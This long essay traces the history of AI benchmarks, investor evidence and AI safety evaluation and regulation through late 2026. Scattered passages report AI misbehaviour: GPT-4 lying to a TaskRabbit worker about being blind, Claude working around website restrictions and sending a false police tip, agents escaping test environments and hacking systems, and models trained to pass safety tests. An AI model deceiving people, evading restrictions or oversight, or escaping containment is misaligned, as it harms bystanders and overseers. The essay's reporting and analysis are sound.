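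They disagreed sharply about whether the change had been good. Some regretted that funders had stopped backing ideas that scored badly at first, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others thought benchmarks had brought people together to exchange ideas and had finally got rid of methods that were elegant but did not work.

### A productive field and a narrower one

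Koch and Peterson think both groups are right. They base this on 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences. They searched the papers for terms associated with five approaches to AI and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so its share shrank as the field grew.

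They attribute this to what outside scoring rewards. Newcomers could contribute quickly, without first taking sides on a theory of intelligence. But a score that counts only accuracy gives no credit for a model that people can understand, or that needs little data or electricity. Once a high score becomes the way to publish, the safest plan for a young researcher is to improve the current winner slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because some improvement was guaranteed.

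The dates suggest that scoring alone did not narrow the field. For 25 years after DARPA's first contest, researchers competed on benchmarks and still worked on decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. Koch and Peterson accept this, but argue that reviewers and theorists in those years still asked about other qualities, and that computers were too weak for any one method to dominate. Journals often printed learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could look good even if it did not win. After 2012, large data sets and graphics chips favoured neural networks so heavily that other methods could not keep up. Researchers could see that advantage in benchmark scores and were rewarded for following it. No one knows how much variety would have survived if research had been judged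 differently.

The outside party was also no longer a government agency. By the 2010s, large technology companies were paying for much of the research, and their staff and those of elite universities created most of the widely used benchmarks. Kenneth Church told Koch and Peterson, "NIST no longer matters." Researchers commonly downloaded a public test set and reported their own scores. Benchmarks had become widespread, but the independence that had made DARPA's tests convincing to a funder was rarer.

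*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) starts from the same weakness, which is that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and used them thousands of times, whereas statisticians would lock a test set away. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' charges, including that benchmarks give large companies an advantage. He defends benchmarks on the grounds that the rankings hold up even though the scores do not. A model's accuracy can change a good deal from one set of pictures to another, but the better of two models on ImageNet is usually the better one elsewhere.

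To test whether years of public competition on ImageNet had taught researchers only the quirks of that data set, researchers built another, ImageNot, which was the same size but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main models of the ImageNet years on ImageNot from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that the competition had taught researchers more than ImageNet's quirks.

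It is a weaker answer to Koch and Peterson. A ranking includes only models that somebody has built, so it cannot show how an abandoned approach would have done with ten years of the same money and attention. Rankings are also of limited use to a funder with ALPAC's question. ALPAC could see that program B was better than program C, but it needed to know whether either was good enough to use. Hardt himself doubts that rankings will stay as stable for language models, which may have been trained on the test material.

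### The historical cases compared

The table below shows which of the four steps occurred in each case up to 2021. The last column includes money that depended on a test even if nobody had withdrawn it earlier. No case shows all four steps beyond dispute. British AI and expert systems had broken promises and disillusioned funders, but no regular tests followed. In computer purchasing and DARPA's language grants under Tether, money depended on tests, but no known crisis came before them.

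DARPA's speech programme, for which Liberman devised his account, comes closest to the full sequence, but every step is open to argument, from the promises to the grants. Harpy largely met the one definite target on record, and the grants began before the first results.

| Case | Promises | Disillusioned funders | Imposed evaluation | Support depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954–66 | Present | Disputed | Present, but only once | Absent |
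| Shared handwriting data, from about 1959 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Computer purchasing, 1962–82 | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Speech understanding, 1969–76 | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Absent |
| British AI, 1973 | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| DARPA speech programme, 1985–94 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
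| Text Retrieval Conference, 1990s | Absent | Absent | Disputed: NIST ran it, but groups could volunteer | Absent for unpaid groups |
| DARPA language grants, from 2001 | Absent | Absent | Present, by one account | Present, by one account |
| ImageNet, 2009–17 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disputed |

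## Capability claims, 2022 to 2026: whether investors demand proof

In Time's *The AI History That Explains Fears of a Bubble* (2025), Bernard Koch and David Peterson applied their history of benchmarks to the current AI boom. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had become the first company worth $5 trillion, while OpenAI had not made a profit and was spending billions of investors' dollars a year. By their account, investors were counting on a great deal of automation within three to five years, but nobody had a reliable way to tell whether it would happen.

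Koch and Peterson write that for three decades researchers had improved AI on narrow tasks with a right answer, such as transcribing a recording. Customers now ask language models for work that has no right answer, such as slide presentations. A good annual review looks different from a good start-up pitch, but people can recognize both. So users judge new models as much by "vibe tests", their general impression of the answers, as by scores. Koch and Peterson see a parallel with expert systems, which attracted money through early successes such as automating loan applications but could not manage harder tasks. The critic Hubert Dreyfus said at the time that calling such systems progress towards real intelligence was like calling the first primate to climb a tree a step towards the moon.

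Koch and Peterson argue that without better tests, an investor can't distinguish a boom that will last from one that won't, but they don't predict another bust. In their Time essay, they write that DARPA turned to benchmarks only after expert systems collapsed, although the agency had planned its speech tests before then. They also write that researchers were surprised when language models began to write fluent text, because no benchmark measured that ability. Benchmark scores could therefore also mislead investors by understating progress, as they would have for anyone who relied on them in the late 2010s.

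### What AI had done by late 2026

Some of the best evidence of progress since then has come from outside benchmarks. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof of its generalised form in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also cites computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a gold-medal performance in the finals of the leading university programming contest.

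A computer can check a proof without a sample of test questions, and the reader doesn't have to trust the company that produced it. Koch and Peterson count scientific hypotheses among the things that no benchmark can score, but in mathematics one can check the result directly. Slide presentations are as hard to score as before. The faults that researchers have found in current benchmarks affect how well a score ranks models or predicts their usefulness, but those faults are no reason to think that the models don't work.

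### Private tries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, looks like an answer to the problem of tasks with no right answer. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ),

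where β is a model's strength. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so that beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

The method assumes that each published score is an unbiased measurement. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. If a company tries N versions and keeps the best score, then

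E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ],

which means that the best of several noisy measurements is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their models without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck easily explains the gap. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, as is usual, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high by luck alone. Meta's versions presumably differed, so Meta could also have picked one that really did suit the Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

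Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The version ranked on the Arena was an experimental model, tuned for conversation, that people could not download. Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena did not guarantee that the model on its public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

Large companies also collected more of the visitors' requests, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it gained little on other tasks.

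Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena, and they began to investigate because one of its models seemed to come up less often than rival models. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives. They mainly recommend that the Arena publish every score, including scores for private versions. NIST could insist on seeing each laboratory's output in the 1980s because it tested for the agency that paid them, but the Arena began as an academic project and pays nobody to take part.

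### The scores that companies choose to announce

Companies now report most scores in their own announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 per cent) in only one release.

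Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it. In others they called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks mostly to tell a story of progress that helps them in the market.

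Baack and colleagues give stronger evidence that companies pick flattering labels than that buyers can't compare models. Buyers need only a few shared tests to compare models, even if each company adds many others. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements, and 74.5 per cent mentioned at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. They also left out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release.

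Criticism of a test appears to have done little to reduce its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60 per cent of the exam's mentions in announcements came after the review, but the exam was new in 2025, so its use would probably have grown anyway. The review also cast doubt on at most about 5 per cent of the whole exam, because chemistry and biology (including medicine) make up only 18 per cent of it.

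The lack of neutral testers is harder to explain away. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in these announcements, 43.9 per cent worked in industry and 0.4 per cent in government, and OpenAI highlighted ten tests that it had made itself. Many of the independent measurements come from one organisation. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists 71 measurements that forecasters might use to track AI progress, and 52 of them came from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of task a model can complete half of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Costa chose the sample for a particular forecasting problem, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere. He does not fault METR's work, but 52 results from one set of tasks can all share the same error.

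Baack and colleagues cite a review that describes a "trust crisis" in AI evaluation. On this evidence, most of the people who have lost trust are researchers who study tests. It would be a credibility crisis in Liberman's sense only if the people paying for AI lost trust too.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed their exam around a common customer complaint that a model capable of brilliant work can also fail at something trivial. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 questions come in 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

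The researchers tested 18 models. The best five gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try and, given several tries, could solve every group. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of wrong answers. Google designed the test, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4 per cent.

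Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). It will get through a 20-step process without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰), so a business may not be able to automate the process even though the model handles each step well.

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these easy questions are not typical. This makes the exam efficient at finding weaknesses, but a customer can't use it to estimate how often a model will fail at ordinary work. Google has published about a fifth of the questions and withheld the rest.

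A public test can also stay useful for some time. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* cites GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023. Models took about two years to approach the maximum score, even though a new type of model, trained to reason at length before answering, arrived in the meantime.

### Code written and software released

Customers want to know what a model will do for their business, and researchers have studied this most closely in programming. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed company, each of which gave a random subset of developers an early AI assistant that suggested how to complete a piece of code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points,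 so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.

METR's own trial in 2025 had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial was small and the tools have improved a great deal since, but it is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

More recent evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company would measure output by counting merged pull requests (proposed code changes that it had accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Early users of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted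 it, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The study instead compared developers' monthly output with their own output before they used AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in those months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. The number of changes that developers later had to undo did not grow disproportionately, but each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The company's chosen measure captured the gain in speed but not this change in review.

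He and colleagues consider the result an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' spending on it. Other companies may also see less change in reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in public AI projects people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but that the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

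Developers still have to turn merged pull requests into a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of tools: assistants that complete code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three.

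| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They explain the pattern by bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. In their model, the output of each stage depends on how easily AI's work can replace human effort at the next one. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the formula is

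Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is finished output, X is the code coming in, H is human effort, and 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate this elasticity at 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code raises it only to the cube root of 2, or 1.26. To get more than that, a company has to speed up its reviewers or do without them, as the company in the other study had begun to do.

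The two studies are consistent, because pull requests come in the middle of the table. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies make for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

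### The bubble fears of 2025 and the money that followed

Koch and Peterson were writing at the end of an autumn of worry about an AI bubble. All three historians interviewed for Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) thought AI was in one. In December, EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) compared American share prices with those before the crash of 1929 and the dot-com crash of 2000.

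These warnings came from observers, and most concerned prices. Fortune's (2025) account of the dot-com crash starts with the US Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates from about 4.7 per cent in early 1999 to 6.5 per cent by May 2000, making safe investments more attractive. The internet worked throughout, and Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, makes the related point that a technology can transform the economy without making money for the companies at the forefront. An investor could therefore believe everything that AI companies say about their models and still sell the shares, so a crash alone would not show that funders had stopped believing researchers.

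There had been no such crash by early December 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public on 26 October. According to the Associated Press, it sold 980 million shares on 19 November at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest first offering on record. The shares rose 17 per cent that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. These swings in Anthropic's share price suggest that investors disagreed about what the company was worth, but they were still investing in AI.

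So the sequence had not completed even its first step. In late 2025, investors expected the automation to arrive between 2028 and 2030, so nobody can yet say that the industry has failed to deliver it.

### What investors and customers ask to see

Share buyers could see Anthropic's earnings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to have its annual accounts audited. The reluctant accountants Theodore Porter describes argued with regulators over rules of this kind in the 1930s. But the law does not require independent tests of what the company's models can do. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the Securities and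 Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

Revenue is fairly good evidence that a product works, because it reflects the decisions of many customers who could have bought from a rival. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had fallen behind in practical quality. If he is right, customers noticed within months and spent some of their money elsewhere. The speech researchers DARPA funded in the 1980s had no comparable sales to show, so DARPA needed a test score more than these investors do.

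Revenue is much weaker evidence of what models will be able to do later, which is most of what investors were paying for. At $1.75 trillion, the company was valued at about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or 12 years of revenue at that rate. In his reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Koch and Peterson's worry is most convincing here, because neither current sales nor a current benchmark can show whether the plan will succeed.

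At least one agreement has made payments depend on an outside judgment of capability. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. This differs from DARPA's arrangement because OpenAI did not have to pass an evaluation to receive Microsoft's money, and a positive verdict would have ended the revenue sharing.

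Business customers often run their own tests. The three companies whose trials Cui and colleagues combined had run them in the ordinary course of business, and the software company with the doubling target counted its own pull requests. Published scores seem to satisfy few of the people who work with these models. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of practitioners' views on benchmarks, recorded 76 remarks about problems with existing tests and 14 about areas that already had enough tests. A company that tries a model on its own work gets results relevant to its needs, but it usually doesn't share them, so the next buyer has to start again.

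Some employers had evidently already made up their minds about AI, and put pressure on their staff to use it rather than on suppliers to prove that it works. He and colleagues mention that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told all its employees that it expected them to use AI effectively, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not start using AI tools.

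The US Department of Defense may come closest to DARPA's old arrangement. According to a newsletter article, *AI Evaluation*, the department wants to be able to use new models within 30 days of their public release and has set new criteria suppliers must meet, including a test of "model objectivity". If contracts come to depend on these criteria, the department will be setting tests as a buyer, as federal agencies did when they bought computers in the 1970s. It may not have suitable tests yet. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 8,208 studies of benchmarks for language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and finds that only a small share deal with defence.

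## Safety evaluations, 2022 to 2026: from voluntary tests to conditions of release

By 2022 people inside the AI industry wanted tests of the damage models might cause, although investors asked for little outside proof of what the models could do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers, according to the model's system card, a document describing a model's risks and safeguards. It also invited ARC Evals, a team at the small non-profit Alignment Research Center, to test whether GPT-4 could gather money and computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown.

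In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC still found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, although it did not test the final version OpenAI released. No law required the tests, and ARC had no power to delay the release.

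### The case for testing dangerous capabilities

Two months after the release, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made a general case for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Developers do not choose each of a general-purpose model's abilities, and some surprise them. A future model might be good at breaking into computer systems, manipulating people or designing weapons even if nobody had tried to make it so, and its developer could find this out only by testing.

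"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (2023) proposed testing whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it was inclined to. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack and building other AI systems. To judge a model's inclinations, testers would look for signs that it pursued goals nobody had given it or resisted shutdown. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that its training had gone wrong.

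The paper excludes the harm models do by performing important tasks badly, since existing tests already deal with that. Shevlane and colleagues worried that models would work too well, whereas John Pierce had worried that speech recognisers worked too poorly.

Thirteen of the 21 people who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They knew the technology better than most outsiders, but they were also proposing rules for their own employers. Some of their suggestions went well beyond voluntary testing. They thought regulation could set a minimum time for tests before release, and that a company might one day need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator for a risky training run.

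### From Bletchley to the safety institutes

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework". A few days later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and the 28 countries that took part, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, particularly through cyberattacks and biotechnology. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test models before and after release.

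Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to run safety evaluations. The American one was part of NIST, which had run DARPA's speech tests in the 1980s. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results. The institutes depended on companies' cooperation and could not stop a release.

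At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. Governments also agreed to work through a network of institutes that would do research, run tests and issue guidance. Germany was still setting up its institute in 2026. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that the German institute's mandate seems to focus mainly on how advanced models affect the country's cybersecurity, though officials have since suggested a broader one.

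In October 2023 President Biden ordered frontier companies to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. He called the requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices", according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026).

### How a threshold leads to a decision

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks over the next eight months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) describes these policies as tying each company's deployment decisions to thresholds that the company sets for itself.

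The company first names a capability it considers dangerous and decides what safeguards it would need if a model showed signs of it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological or chemical weapon. The company then tests the model for signs of that capability. If it finds them, it releases the model only when the safeguards are in place.

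Anthropic went through this process with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests did not show that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but the company could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included programs that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons, and tighter security to keep thieves from copying the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it announced the safeguards, so the test results set the conditions for using the model without preventing its release.

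Testing takes time, and a model can become more capable between one test and the next. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by leaving a margin. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its training has used an amount of computing power D (adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The company aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm at a sixth of that amount, D/6, and to run them whenever the amount had grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model is just below D/6 at one test and raises no alarm. The next test comes at

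4 × D/6 = 2D/3,

which is still less than D, so the company gets its warning before the model becomes dangerous. If it had tested only after eightfold growth, the warning could have come at 8D/6, which is too late.

The calculation works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily with computing power. Shevlane and colleagues warned that some abilities appear only in larger models, and that others can go unnoticed for a long time. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it answered some questions much better when prompted to reason step by step.

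They also saw that a company could train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, and compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Their remedy was to keep some tests private, as NIST had withheld recordings from speech laboratories.

All of this depended on the companies keeping their word. Each chose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and could rewrite its framework if following it became inconvenient.

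### Duties in European and American state law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was the first of these laws to require testing. This requirement applies to companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe, and the Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must evaluate their models using standardised protocols, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

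This duty had little enforcement in its first year. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can release a model without the Commission's approval, but it can later lose the right to sell it in Europe.

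American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

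New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue limit. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

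At the rate Anthropic earned revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times a state fine of $1 million. The company took in $1 million every eight minutes, so a state fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a model. Publication may matter more, because a company's rivals, customers and employees can read its published framework and may catch the company breaking it.

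California's law also turned a voluntary practice into an obligation. The leading companies already had safety frameworks when it passed, so it mostly required them to keep doing what they had promised. It did not set their thresholds. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is closer to the kind of release condition that Shevlane and colleagues had suggested.

### The American framework of June 2026

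The federal government moved from rejecting compulsory reporting to controlling individual releases in less than 18 months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional abilities in cybersecurity, including hacking. The White House began drafting an order on frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an early version, which reportedly asked companies to share models with the government for up to 90 days. The administration withdrew that version on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

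The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June, directs agencies to create a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it does not require a licence or permit.

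On paper, then, a company loses nothing by refusing to take part. Based on the order's wording, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps in the plan. For example, major developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

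Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, and did not restore them until 1 July.

Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, Axios reported. Ten days later, Constantin wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that the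 administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Adam Conner called this a licensing system in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the progressive think tank where he works, which opposes Trump. He used the same description in October in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Think tanks with very different politics agree. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a "licensing system in disguise" and expected companies that avoided the tests to face retaliation. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

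Their case rests partly on what happened to Anthropic, which may have another explanation. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a similar suspicion, that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and were using regulation to hurt a company they disliked.

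OpenAI's experience is better evidence of a licensing system. The government had no comparable dispute with OpenAI, yet the company held back a finished model when officials asked and released it widely once they agreed. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models for 19 days. Because the government could do this, it did not need a formal penalty for companies that refused voluntary tests.

The arrangement is still some way from an evaluation regime, because outsiders cannot see whether agreed tests determine the outcome. The benchmark is classified, whereas DARPA's speech researchers knew how NIST would score them. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to get information about the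 framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*; Allen writes for Protect Democracy). Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as one more example of the administration preferring broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking.

### Incidents and warnings in 2026

Some of the pressure for stricter rules in 2026 came from AI companies' own staff. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

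In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July one of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the company's two-month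 delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But some of these actions had happened during tests meant to reveal dangers before they reached anyone. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that tests could themselves cause harm. They cited ARC's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker as a test that affected someone outside the laboratory, and imagined a model escaping during a badly run test of whether it could spread by itself.

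Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Commission had already asked them how they contained and tested their models. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission's legal position was uncertain because some lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

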